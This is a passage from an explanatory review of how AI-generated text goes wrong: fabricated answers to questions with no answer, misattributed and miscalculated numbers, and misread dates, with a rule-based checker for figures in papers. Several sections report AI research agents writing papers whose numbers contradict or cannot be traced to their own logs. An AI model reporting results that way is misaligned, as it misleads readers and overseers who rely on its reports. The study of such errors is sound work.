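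Two types of question test for invention. One asks about a person or other entity with a plausible name that the program kept out of the documents, so the correct answer is "Unknown". The other asks for a detail that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions to which the model gives a specific answer.

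Roig regards any specific answer about an absent entity as definite fabrication. Such an answer lacks support, but the model may have copied a figure from another person's record, in which case the number is misattributed rather than invented. The fabrication rate also applies only to questions likely to prompt invention. A model that fabricates 10% of these answers may not invent 10% of the facts in its summaries.

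A model's ability to find facts was a poor guide to whether it would invent them. In a test with equal numbers of ordinary questions and questions about missing information, Roig found that GLM-4.5 answered 96.7% of the ordinary questions correctly and fabricated answers to 2.1% of the others. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95.1% of the ordinary questions correctly but fabricated answers to 17.3% of the others. Scoring only the ordinary questions would have made the two models look nearly equal.

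Roig also varied the amount of text in the prompt, from about 32,000 tokens to 200,000. The results for four of the models show how differently they responded:

| Model | Fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens | At 128,000 | At 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 10.2% | 22.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6.8% | 15.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 53.4% | 45.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 40.9% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

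Only four of the eleven models tested at all three lengths had a higher fabrication rate at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, so the data are less clear than Roig's conclusion that most models fabricate more as the text gets longer. The shortest test had only about eleven questions that measured fabrication, which each model answered eight times. Roig suspects that this small number of questions explains Qwen3-Next-80B's high rate on that test.

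A larger follow-up gives stronger evidence that length affects fabrication. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models with more questions. The lowest fabrication rate of any model was 1.19% at 32,000 tokens and nearly three times as high at 128,000. At 200,000 tokens, every model's rate exceeded 10%. But only eleven models took the longest test, and GLM-4.5, which had one of the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens, was not among them. Part of the rise in the lowest rate may therefore be due to the different set of models. Both studies used open-weight models that were weaker than the best systems now available.

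The follow-up also tested temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Many users set it to zero, hoping for more factual answers. Roig found that zero gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but that most models fabricated less at higher settings.

### Long answers about research papers

Larger models can do much better when the evidence is a single document and the questions have answers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* tested four models on 24 papers about a possible link between a virus and breast cancer. Three specialists answered the same questions about each paper. The researchers compared 75 long answers from each model with the specialists' combined answers and checked any extra information against the paper.

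*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* counts both hallucinations (fabricated information) and distortions (misreadings of the text). Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had none. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had two and GPT-5 Nano had seven, some of which repeated the same mistake. The paper describes these errors as misinterpretations of technical details, not fabrications in the usual sense. For example, GPT-5 Nano misread a table of counts and wrongly reported that a study lacked appropriate controls.

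Finding no errors in 75 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4% at the usual 95% confidence level, if the answers were independent. But they came from only 24 papers and a few repeated questions, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The same models did make things up in another part of the study, where they had to look for contradictions within the papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported or misread one nonexistent contradiction, GPT-5 two and GPT-5 Nano four. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the figures for some subgroups did not add up to the total, although its own answer showed that they did. As with RIKER, the errors appeared when the models had to look for something that might not be there.

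The study also shows that whether a claim counts as unsupported depends on the evidence used to check it. Across the four models, 246 of the 300 long answers contained information that the specialists had not mentioned. The papers supported the additions in 237 of those answers. If the researchers had checked only against the specialists' answers, they would have marked all the additions as unsupported.

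### Context-memory conflict

One proposed cause of unfaithful claims is *context-memory conflict*, in which the evidence disagrees with what a model learned in training and the model follows its training. A likely example is Mistral-7B's response to a passage used by Bao and colleagues. The passage describes the drummer of the American band Rage Against the Machine, then correctly calls Rage a German heavy metal band. The model confused the two bands and wrote that the passage was wrong to call Rage German, because Rage Against the Machine is American.

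This explanation applies only if the evidence and the model's memory give different answers. It does not cover a model that adds a year to its summary of an article that gives none, because the model is then using memory to fill a gap rather than to override the evidence. It also does not readily explain the fabricated answers in RIKER. A program made up the people and contracts, so the training data are unlikely to have contained a different rent or deposit for them.

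An annotator can rarely tell from the output alone why a model produced an unsupported claim. To test for context-memory conflict, researchers change the evidence, for instance to something implausible, and check whether the output changes with it.

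## Wrong numbers

A figure in a generated text can go wrong in at least six ways. The table below illustrates them with the fictitious drug trial.

| Type | Output sentence | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Altered value | Average systolic pressure fell by 7 mmHg on the drug. | The passage gives 6 |
| Misattributed number | Average systolic pressure fell by 2 mmHg on the drug. | The 2 belongs to the placebo |
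| Wrong unit or scale | The trial followed the adults for 12 months. | The passage gives weeks |
| Bad rounding | The trial followed about 300 adults. | To the nearest hundred, 240 is 200 |
| Bad arithmetic | Average systolic pressure fell by 3 mmHg more on the drug than on placebo. | 6 minus 2 is 4 |
| No source | The average participant was 54 years old. | The passage gives no ages |

The passage contradicts the first five sentences but neither supports nor contradicts the last, so the age is an invented fact. A misattributed number doesn't always contradict the evidence. Suppose a summary said that diastolic pressure (the lower number in a reading) fell by 6 mmHg. The passage gives that figure for systolic pressure, but it doesn't rule out the same fall in diastolic pressure.

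Published counts often merge these types. For example, *Input Matters* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2025) reports 1.82 number errors per 100 words in one model's basketball summaries, but puts them all in one category.

### Examples of each type

Altered values are hardest to notice when they are close to the true ones. *FinGround* (2026) describes a program that checks financial text claim by claim. On 50 claims with values within 5% of the truth, the program caught 71.4% of the errors. With an added numerical tolerance threshold, it caught 89% of such errors, but its false alarm rate rose by 8.3 percentage points.

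Misattributed numbers occur in ordinary summaries as well as technical ones. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of human faithfulness labels, includes a football summary that puts Barcelona "six points clear". In the source, the manager is six games away from winning the title. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents about US company filings and found many such errors. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, gave ExxonMobil's debt due within a year as $4,892 million. That figure covers only the long-term debt falling due. Including bank loans, the total was $4,955 million.

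A unit error can change a figure a thousandfold. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 5.5 read a column of dollars as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into $0.54 million. The right unit may also depend on a rule that doesn't appear beside the figure. US investment managers list their shareholdings on Form 13F, where they reported values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and have reported them in dollars since.

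Rounding too early in a calculation causes errors. *FinChain* (2025), a test of financial reasoning, records that GPT-5-mini rounded 175.5 credits down to 175 before multiplying by $2.03, which gave a rebate of $355.25, about a dollar too low. In another *FinChain* example, a model needed a number of shares to work out a company's market value and assumed 500 million. That number had no source, so correct arithmetic could not have fixed the answer.

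Bad arithmetic, in the strict sense, is a wrong calculation from correct inputs. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, isolates it by telling the judge to assume that the inputs, units and formula are correct. Jiang and colleagues use a slightly wider category that also includes using the wrong formula.

Labels such as "calculation error" can cover much more than faulty arithmetic. In a 2026 contest on auditing company accounts, systems had to give the value that a filing reported and the value implied by its other figures. The organizers recorded a calculation error if the reported value was right and the implied value wrong. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, noticed that for one of the contest's three rules, the implied value was the reported value with its sign reversed in all 110 practice cases. One of the two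 top entries made 15 errors, 14 of them under that rule. Three of the 15 concerned the reported value, and the other 12 were recorded as calculation errors. If the final test followed the same pattern as the practice cases, at least 11 of those 12 were in cases that needed only a sign change. Beskorovainyi attributes such errors to choosing the wrong fact or method, which a calculator would not fix.

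### Rounded and approximate numbers

A rounded number agrees with the evidence if the original value rounds to it at the precision the writer chose. Let u be the value in the evidence, v the number in the text and d its number of decimal places. The test is then

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

or half a unit of the last digit. Suppose that the evidence gives a fall of 6.4 mmHg. A summary that says "6 mmHg" passes, because the difference of 0.4 is less than 0.5. A summary that says "6.0 mmHg" fails, because the extra digit reduces the tolerance to 0.05.

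Alfaqeeh and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both use this tolerance, and Zhu and colleagues double it if the text includes a hedge such as "about". The rule works less well for round numbers. Applied literally, it would let "about 50 years" cover anything from 49 to 51, although many readers would also accept 48. The final zero in "50" doesn't show whether the writer was rounding to the nearest year or the nearest ten. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a proposed protocol for checking figures, deals with this by letting each number have its own matching policy. A policy may require an exact match or allow rounding, a change of scale (such as "thousand" for 1,000), or a set tolerance for numbers with a qualifier.

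Adding "about" to a wrong number doesn't always make it acceptable. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tests verifiers with pairs of approximations, and treats "about 50 years" as a fair restatement of "50 years" but "about 5 years" as a false one. *NumPert* (2025) produces false approximations by multiplying the original value by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 and then rounding. These are clear cases, so a verifier's success on them is little help in predicting how it would treat "about 50" when the evidence gives 46.

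### Derived numbers

The evidence supports a number that it does not contain if a reader can calculate it, under four conditions:

- The evidence gives every input, and gives it for the right quantity.
- The operation matches the words.
- The arithmetic is correct.
- Any rounding is within the tolerance.

The drug trial shows why the second condition is needed. The fall was 6 on the drug and 2 on placebo, so the fall on the drug was three times as large. It was 200% larger, because the difference of 4 is twice the placebo figure. A summary that gave it as 300% larger would have used the right inputs and divided them correctly, but "larger" refers to the difference, not the ratio.

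Zhu and colleagues apply similar conditions by recording each input and repeating the calculation. In one answer, an agent added ExxonMobil's debt due within a year ($4,955 million) to its long-term debt ($36,755 million) and correctly reported a total of $41.71 billion. In another, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to say how the value of an investment firm's largest positions had changed over a quarter. It correctly subtracted two figures for Alphabet shares and reported a rise of $243.54 million, but it left out the largest position, a holding in an S&P 500 index fund that had risen in value by $70.7 million.

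### Numbers in papers by AI research agents

The most detailed evidence on misattributed numbers comes from papers written by AI agents. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Into the Unknown*) gave nine agents 15 open research problems each, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. For each problem, the agent received a published paper with its code and data. It had to run new experiments and write a follow-up paper, reporting only numbers that a reader could trace to the logs. A language-model judge found integrity failures in 114 of the 135 papers, and in 85 of them some reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.

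Alfaqeeh and colleagues wanted to know whether the agents had made up such numbers or taken them from the wrong place. They selected 256 numbers from 18 of the papers, compared each one with the agent's files and gave it one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result in the files gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for a different experiment, measure, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
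| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the program extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 211 numbers that were results, 53 lacked support, and 47 of those (89%) appeared in the files but referred to something else. The sample deliberately included many numbers likely to be traceable, and reweighting to correct for this lowers the share to 81%.

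The wrong-source numbers followed a few recurring patterns:

| Pattern | In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity (closeness to the ideal result) of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline it was meant to improve on |
| Wrong aggregation | An average error over three runs | The error from a single run, or a different measure of error |
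| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for the control | An error of 0.1437 for another version of the method |
| Unrelated line | A figure of 1.57 for how much longer a quantum circuit became | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting instead of result | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a configuration file |

Some of these mistakes, such as reporting the baseline's score as the new method's score, could change a paper's conclusion.

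The timer reading points to a weakness in the 81% figure. A number counted as "wrong source" if it appeared anywhere in the files for another quantity, even by coincidence, and coincidences were common. To test this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted each reported number by seven units in its last digit. About 88% of these false values also matched something in the files, or 72% when the program ignored bulk data such as long lists of measurements. An agent that made up all its unsupported numbers could therefore have produced a similar figure.

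The patterns are better evidence of misattribution than the count. Misattribution is an obvious explanation when a baseline score is reported for the proposed method, but not when a number matches a timer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that numbers matched unrelated lines in only a few cases, though they don't give a total for each pattern. The judge's verdicts on individual criteria also fit their explanation. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the text matched the code and 38% of those on whether numbers were traceable, but only 1% of those for results typed directly into the code. However, a made-up number would also fail a traceability check, so these rates can't distinguish misattribution from fabrication.

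The six "not found" numbers do not prove fabrication either. Some came from earlier publications, and others seem to be calculations that the agent made while writing and never saved. Such a calculation is supported if the files contain its inputs and it meets the four conditions for derived numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used a stricter standard that required the files to contain the result itself.

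### From matching values to matching contexts

The simplest automatic check is to search the files for each reported number. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' two samples, this search accepted every traceable number, but also 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers. Misattributed numbers pass, as the swapped number in the drug trial would, and many other wrong numbers pass by chance. *LOOMSUM* (2026), a project on summarising documents that contain tables, warns its graders about this problem and lets them mark a number as correct only if it has the right measure, entity, unit and reporting period.

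Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around the numbers as well as the numbers themselves. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. **Collect the claims.** The checker takes each number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, and at least two significant digits. It also records the nearby text or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
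2. **Collect the evidence.** It records every number in the result files, along with the words in its label and file path. It leaves out the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
3. **Match the values.** It looks for results within half a unit of the claim's last digit. For percentages it also looks for the equivalent fraction, so 8.04% matches 0.0804.
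4. **Compare the contexts.** It scores each match by the words that the claim and the result have in common, ignores bulk data and keeps the highest score.
5. **Try false values.** It replaces the claim's number with ten nearby decoys, which differ by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units of the last digit in either direction, and scores each in the same way.

If C is the set of words around the claim and E the set around the result, the score in the fourth step is

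s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where the bars mean the number of words in a set. Suppose that a sentence has nine relevant words and a result's label has four. If they share two words, there are 11 different words in total, and the score is 2 / (√11 × √9), or about 0.20. With one shared word it would be about 0.10. A long, generic label has a lower score because it increases the total number of words.

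The checker certifies a claim if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy. The decoys guard against files with so many similar numbers that almost any value would match one with a suitable label. If the value has a match but the claim fails either test, the checker marks it "unattributed". If the value has no match outside the bulk data, the checker marks it "untraced".

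One of the papers gives an entropy (a measure of disorder) of 0.8749 bits. The files contain 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The two values differ by 0.00003, within the tolerance of 0.00005, and the context score is 0.38. None of the decoys, which range from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scores as high. The checker therefore certifies the claim, and the human annotators also judged it traceable.

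Another paper gives 0.1000 as the result for an encoder, a component that converts sensor data into a more useful form. This value matches 24 entries in the files, so a simple search would accept it. But the best match is a configuration setting with a context score of 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker leaves the claim unattributed. The annotators labelled it "wrong source". Because the margin is so narrow, the result can depend on where the researchers set the threshold, which they did before labelling any claims.

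### How well the checker works

The checker's precision is the share of accepted claims that are traceable, and its recall is the share of traceable claims that it accepts. Across all the labelled results, it accepted 85 claims, of which 78 were traceable, giving a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In papers that the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of the 29 accepted claims were traceable.

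Most of the checker's protection against misattribution comes from the context score. Without decoys, the score also had a precision of 92%, and it found more of the traceable claims. The decoys helped the checker reject false values. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested it on deliberately changed numbers, adding the decoy test reduced the share it certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

They also compared the checker with Claude Opus 5.5, which received the same labelling guide, paper excerpt and three best-matching results that the annotators saw. The comparison covers 129 claims that had played no part in tuning any of the methods:

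| Method | Claims accepted | Of these, traceable | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 74% | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Language-model verifier | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Checker and verifier both accept | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, the language model accepted 19 and the checker accepted seven. Alfaqeeh and colleagues present this as the language model's main weakness. But the model also accepted many more traceable claims, so about one in ten of the numbers each method accepted was wrong. The better choice depends on whether the user would rather settle more claims or let through fewer errors. The language model also relied on results that the checker's matching step had found.

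The checker's recall of 54% is higher than a user should expect, because the sample included a large number of claims the checker could certify. After reweighting, the checker found about a third of the traceable claims in the papers held out for testing.

Most claims that the checker could not certify were still traceable: 80 of 126, and 57% and 72% in the two samples after reweighting. Treating "not certified" as "false" would therefore be wrong more often than right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of the traceable claims that the checker had missed. In 18, a different entry, often a log line or one with a vague label, had the highest score. In 13, the checker had found the right entry but its score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. In the other six, some decoys scored as well as the true value.

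The same caution applies to comparisons between agents. In the 99 papers with checker results, the checker certified an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. These shares are minimum estimates of how many numbers were traceable. Claude Opus 5.5's share was only 14%, although the official judge rated its integrity highly. One possible reason is that the judge had only two or three traceability criteria per paper, so it may have checked the main results and missed problems elsewhere.

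These results come from one benchmark with 15 research problems, and other tasks may produce a different mix of errors. The two annotators were members of the research team, although they agreed on 45 of the 48 claims that both labelled. The study excluded integers because most are counts, indices or years, so its results leave out some serious errors that the judge found, such as a paper's claim of 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. A certified number matches a recorded result, but the experiment behind it may still be flawed.

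### Numbers from company filings

Zhu and colleagues' study of company filings is a second test of how common misattribution is. They asked three agents 540 questions about company accounts, executives' deferred pay and investment managers' shareholdings. The agents had to cite a source for each number. A scoring program checked separately whether the number matched the cited source and whether it had the meaning the agent gave it, including the right company, quantity, period and unit. Because the program compares each number with the cited source rather than a whole collection of files, chance matches are much less of a problem.

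| Agent | Value matches the source | Meaning is right | Right value, wrong meaning, as a share of failing claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 68% |

The last column defines wrong meaning broadly, including unit errors and correct calculations that do not answer the question. Without those calculations, the shares are 72%, 62% and 54%, and misattribution in a broad sense is still the most common fault.

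Questions about groups of related investment firms were especially difficult. GPT-6 Astra was asked how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held, and it answered 256. One firm in the group held 256 shares, but the group as a whole held 2,854,645. On these questions, fewer than half of each agent's numbers had the right meaning, and half of the misattributed numbers were the holdings of a single firm rather than the whole group. The exact rates are uncertain because the questions involved only nine usable groups.

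While developing their scoring program, Zhu and colleagues fixed a series of errors in it, which raised Claude's score for correct meaning from 70.8% to 93.8% on the same answers. A financial analyst later checked a sample of the final results. Of the 152 failed claims in the sample, 131 had the right value but the wrong meaning, which supports the main finding.

A correct number can also come with the wrong source. One agent had to find a limit on deferred pay in Apple's statement for the 2022 financial year, but took the 50% figure from the 2024 statement. The limit was the same in both years. Zhu and colleagues count this as an error of period. The definitions used here treat the claim as supported by the evidence and only the citation as wrong.

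### Corrections in human-written news

People also make numerical mistakes, but apparently in different proportions. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Numbers accounted for 79 of them:

| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 29 | Capital of 30 million yen instead of 35 million |
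| Date | 24 | June 2020 instead of June 2021 |
| Number of digits | 15 | 2 tons instead of 20,000 tons |
| Unit or period | 11 | "Per barrel" instead of "per gallon" |

Some of these are probably slips in typing. In Japanese, for example, "2 tons" and "20,000 tons" differ by a single character.

Misattributed numbers are harder to find in this scheme because it sorts errors by the words the newspaper corrected. One correction changes "sales" to "operating profit". Iwamoto and colleagues count this as a word error, but if a figure went with those words, the number was right and its description was wrong. The 79 corrections therefore can't show whether journalists misattribute numbers as often as AI agents do.

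Iwamoto and colleagues then applied their categories to 620 false answers from two collections of language-model errors. They found only one case involving the number of digits, a unit or period, or the wrong Japanese character, and concluded that these errors are characteristic of human writing. That conclusion may not hold for systems that write from supplied evidence. The answers came from question-answering tests, and researchers had deliberately induced the errors in one collection. Models that read financial tables do make unit errors, as the $542 example shows. Corrections are also an incomplete record of human error, since they include only mistakes that someone noticed and the newspaper chose to correct.

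The study also tested whether GPT-5.4 could find factual errors without consulting any source. Its combined precision and recall score for identifying the wrong words was 52.0% for artificial errors of several kinds but only 16.9% for 147 real ones. Among the artificial errors, it did relatively well on digits and units, probably because these errors often produce absurd results, such as a person who weighs 635 grams. A checker would need a company's records to tell whether its capital is 30 million or 35 million yen, because both amounts are plausible.

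## Wrong dates and times

The number checker for research papers ignored whole numbers, including years. Dates need different rules anyway. A rounding tolerance could accept 2023 in place of 2024, because the two differ by less than 0.05%. A search for matching characters would not connect "12 March 2024", "the second Tuesday in March" and "a week after the last visit", though all three may refer to the same day. The meaning of a phrase such as "last Tuesday" also depends on when and where someone wrote it.

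A date or time can go wrong in at least seven ways. The examples below add some details to the fictitious drug trial.

| Type | Evidence | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The trial ended in March 2024 | It ended in March 2023 |
| Wrong event | The trial ended in March 2024 after 12 weeks of follow-up | It began in March 2024 |
| Wrong reference day | An article of 12 March dates the final visit to "last Tuesday", 5 March | The final visit was on 12 March |
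| Too precise | The trial ended in March 2024 | It ended on 12 March 2024 |
| Wrong duration | Enrolment ran from 2 to 30 October | Enrolment took six weeks |
| Wrong order | Enrolment closed on 30 October, and treatment began on 6 November | Treatment began before enrolment closed |
| Outdated version | A revised registry entry changes the expected end from December 2023 to March 2024 | The trial should end in December 2023 |

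A text can place an event at the wrong time without containing a date, and a program that checks only dates would miss this kind of error. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) describes using GPT-4o to condense notes from a patient's last hospital stay into one sentence for emergency doctors. In early tests, the model wrongly presented past events as part of the current visit. The researchers responded by adding three doctors' summaries of similar cases to the prompt as examples.

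### How precise a date can be

A date covers a range of days, and comparing ranges shows how the evidence relates to a claim. Let S be the set of days on which the event could have happened according to the evidence, and T the set of days that the claim allows. There are three possibilities:

- If S ⊆ T (every day in S is also in T), the evidence establishes the claim.
- If S ∩ T = ∅ (the sets have no day in common), the evidence contradicts the claim.
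- Otherwise, the evidence leaves the claim open.

If the evidence puts the end of the trial in March 2024, S contains the 31 days on which it could have ended. The claim "it ended in 2024" is true for all of them, so the evidence establishes it. "It ended in March 2023" is true for none of them, so the evidence contradicts it. "It ended on 12 March 2024" is true for only one, so it might be true, but the evidence doesn't give the day. This test works for events that fall on a single day. For a period, an annotator has to check the start and the end separately.

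### Working out a relative date

Suppose that a news site in Phoenix, Arizona, covers the trial. The article has a timestamp of 01:30 on Wednesday 13 March 2024 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international reference for time zones. It includes the sentence "The last participant made her final visit last Tuesday at 8 p.m." A summary dates the visit to 12 March. An annotator can check this in six steps:

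1. **Find the writer's local date.** Phoenix is seven hours behind UTC, so it was 6:30 p.m. on Tuesday 12 March when the article appeared.
2. **Check whether the text has changed the reference day.** No other date comes before the sentence, so the reference day is still 12 March.
3. **Resolve the phrase.** On a Tuesday, "last Tuesday" means the one seven days earlier, 5 March.
4. **Attach the date to its event.** 5 March is the date of the final visit, not of the article or the formal end of the trial.
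5. **Convert the time if necessary.** 8 p.m. on 5 March in Phoenix is 3 a.m. on 6 March in UTC. "6 March" would therefore be correct only in a summary that uses UTC and makes this clear.
6. **Compare the result with the claim.** The article gives 5 March and the summary gives 12 March, so the evidence contradicts the summary.

The system may have used the UTC date as the day of publication and counted back from Wednesday 13 March to the most recent Tuesday, 12 March. In that case, the seven-hour time difference caused the one-week error.

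Other tests also resolve the date before judging it. The screening rules in *PACE* (2026), a project on hidden conflicts in users' requests, require a decision based on the calendar date, not the wording alone. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark about documents that change over time, accepts a relative answer only if it gives the right date at the required level of detail.

The second step matters most in longer texts. *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (2026) describes articles that mention "October last year" and then just "November". That November may also be in the previous year, but a program called jaROTE sometimes worked out the year from the publication date instead.

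Some phrases have more than one reasonable reading. If the Phoenix article had appeared on a Wednesday, "last Tuesday" could have meant the day before or the Tuesday of the previous week. *Toward Open Earth Science as Fast and Accessible as Natural Language* (2025) separates such cases from mistakes. It treats taking "last season" to mean the same season a year ago as a clear misreading, but accepts that "this spring" could begin on 1 March or at the equinox. In a test of Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, 3% of answers contained a clear misreading or miscalculation, and another 2% differed from the expected answer but seemed equally reasonable. An audit that allows only one date for each phrase would count both groups as errors.

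The evidence may also fail to establish the order of events. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a reader can't tell whether "on Tuesday" comes before "that Friday" without knowing which week each belongs to.

### Correct dates with the wrong order or duration

A system can have the right dates and still get their order or the time between them wrong. In one example from *SAGE* (2026), a study of a memory system for AI agents, the system retrieved the dates 10 January and 24 January, but the model put them 25 days apart instead of 14. In another, the evidence dated a router's installation to 15 January and a thermostat's to 10 February, but the model got the order wrong. Of 22 errors on questions about time, 12 involved missing evidence, seven were wrong durations and three were mistakes about order or a time qualifier. Annotators also need a rule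 for counting days, because 10 and 24 January are 14 days apart, but the period covers 15 calendar days if both ends count.

Errors in durations include wrong ages, which a list of date errors could easily omit. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* examined 25 German hospital summaries that a language model had written from structured patient data. The model had to work out each patient's age from the dates of birth and discharge, and it got the age wrong in a third of the summaries. The paper proposed calculating the age beforehand and including it in the data.

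Legal deadlines often form chains, in which each date depends on the one before. *Time as Structure* (2026) tests such chains by changing the first date and asking for the later ones. A small model, Gemma 4 E4B, was right 97% of the time at the first link and 93% at the third, while the older Llama 3.1 8B fell from 11% to 3%. A program that stores the intervals and calculates the dates makes no mistakes at this step. If one wrong date in a chain leads to three more, an audit could report four wrong claims or one mistake, so it should state which it is counting.

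### Statements that used to be correct

An outdated statement may agree with the document the system used. In the registry example, a summary that gives December 2023 is faithful to the original entry but contradicts the revised one. The verdict therefore depends on which version is used as evidence, and an audit has to record that version.

If the system received both versions of an entry, it should normally use the later one, but it should use the earlier one to answer a question about what the researchers originally planned. If it received only the old version, the summary is faithful, and the error was in the choice of document. A summary can avoid the problem by naming the version, as in "the original entry gave December 2023 as the expected end". The same applies to rules that change, such as medical guidelines or the units that US investment managers use in their filings.

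### Wrong dates in AI-generated news

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, tested whether language models could find false claims in news stories that they or other models had written. GPT-4o and GLM, a Chinese model, wrote 92 stories from prompts with deliberate errors. One prompt, for example, gave 20 January as the date of the 2024 Australian Open women's final, which took place on 27 January. The researchers split the stories by hand into 1,337 claims and checked them with web searches. Some claims had more than one type of error:

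| Type of error | Claims | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 555 | 42% |
| Location | 357 | 27% |
| Participant | 120 | 9% |
| Time | 87 | 7% |

The 7% depends on the errors the researchers put in the prompts, so it does not estimate how often models get dates wrong. Only six stories had a time error. The researchers also added dates to claims where the context made them clear, so that each claim made sense on its own. One wrong date could therefore appear in many claims. A story that repeated the false date of the tennis final was faithful to its prompt, the only evidence the model had, so the study concerns factual errors and not unfaithful ones.

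Yao and colleagues report how well the models detected false claims in general, but not how well they detected wrong dates. For claims from GPT-4o's own stories, they also tested the effect of giving GPT-4o web search results:

| GPT-4o's verdict | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| False claims correctly rejected, with sound reasoning if any | 38% | 70% |
| False claims accepted as true | 5.5% | 13% |
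| False claims left without a verdict | 56% | 16% |
| True claims correctly accepted | 87% | 67% |

Search helped the model reject false claims but made it less reliable on true ones, partly because many search results were irrelevant. These models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the rates are out of date.

### Temporal errors in HalluTruthQA-4K

In a newer dataset, *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) give temporal errors their own category, and define one as an incorrect "date, year, period, duration, chronological order, or temporal relation". A date that is too precise could instead fall under a separate category for details more specific than the evidence allows. Annotators mark the exact words at fault and mark independent errors separately. They accept equivalent dates in the Islamic (Hijri) and Gregorian calendars.

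The dataset contains 4,000 Arabic questions about Islam, history, science and geography. A small Arabic model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, answered them without supporting documents. Experts checked its answers against reference answers and reliable sources. The temporal errors are therefore failures of the model's memory and don't measure how often a model misreads a date in a document.

The experts found errors in 1,789 answers and marked 2,419 spans. Bekhouche and colleagues give totals only for broad classes of error. Temporal errors are one of eight types in the largest class, "factual contradiction", which accounts for 58.9% of the spans. Temporal errors therefore make up at most 58.9% of the spans, and probably far less.

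One of the dataset's examples shows why a precise count would be difficult. Asked which city was the Arab Capital of Culture for 2024, the model named Sétif in Algeria, but the correct answer was Tripoli in Lebanon. The dataset labels this a temporal error on the grounds that Sétif held the title in 2007, although Algiers was the holder that year. The model supplied only the city, since the year was already in the question, so an annotator could equally well call the error a wrong name.

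### An audit of dates in hospital records

*CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent audit of dates taken from supplied evidence. The audit used 52 hospital discharge summaries for patients with at least one psychiatric diagnosis. These summaries often jump between the current stay and events from years before.

Gemini 2.5 Pro split the summaries into 15,891 short statements, such as a symptom, a test result or a prescription. It then gave each one of four time labels:

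- **Exact**, with a date that appears in the statement itself
- **Approximate**, with a date or range worked out from other information, such as the day of admission
- **Before admission**, for medical history and other background without a date
- **Indeterminate**, if none of the others applied

The prompt included a warning never to guess a date. Annotators working with two psychiatric clinicians reviewed every statement, using separate codes for dates that were wrong, too precise, too coarse or invented. Under these codes, giving only the month is an error if the record is enough to determine the exact day. That is reasonable for a timeline, but in an ordinary summary the month alone would still be faithful.

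The reviewers found 629 errors, and 608 of them (97%) concerned time. The errors affected only about 3.8% of the statements, but 50 of the 52 records had at least one. A common error was to date something that had no date. In 175 cases, the model attached a date to medication the patient was already taking or to personal details such as age, when the correct label was "before admission".

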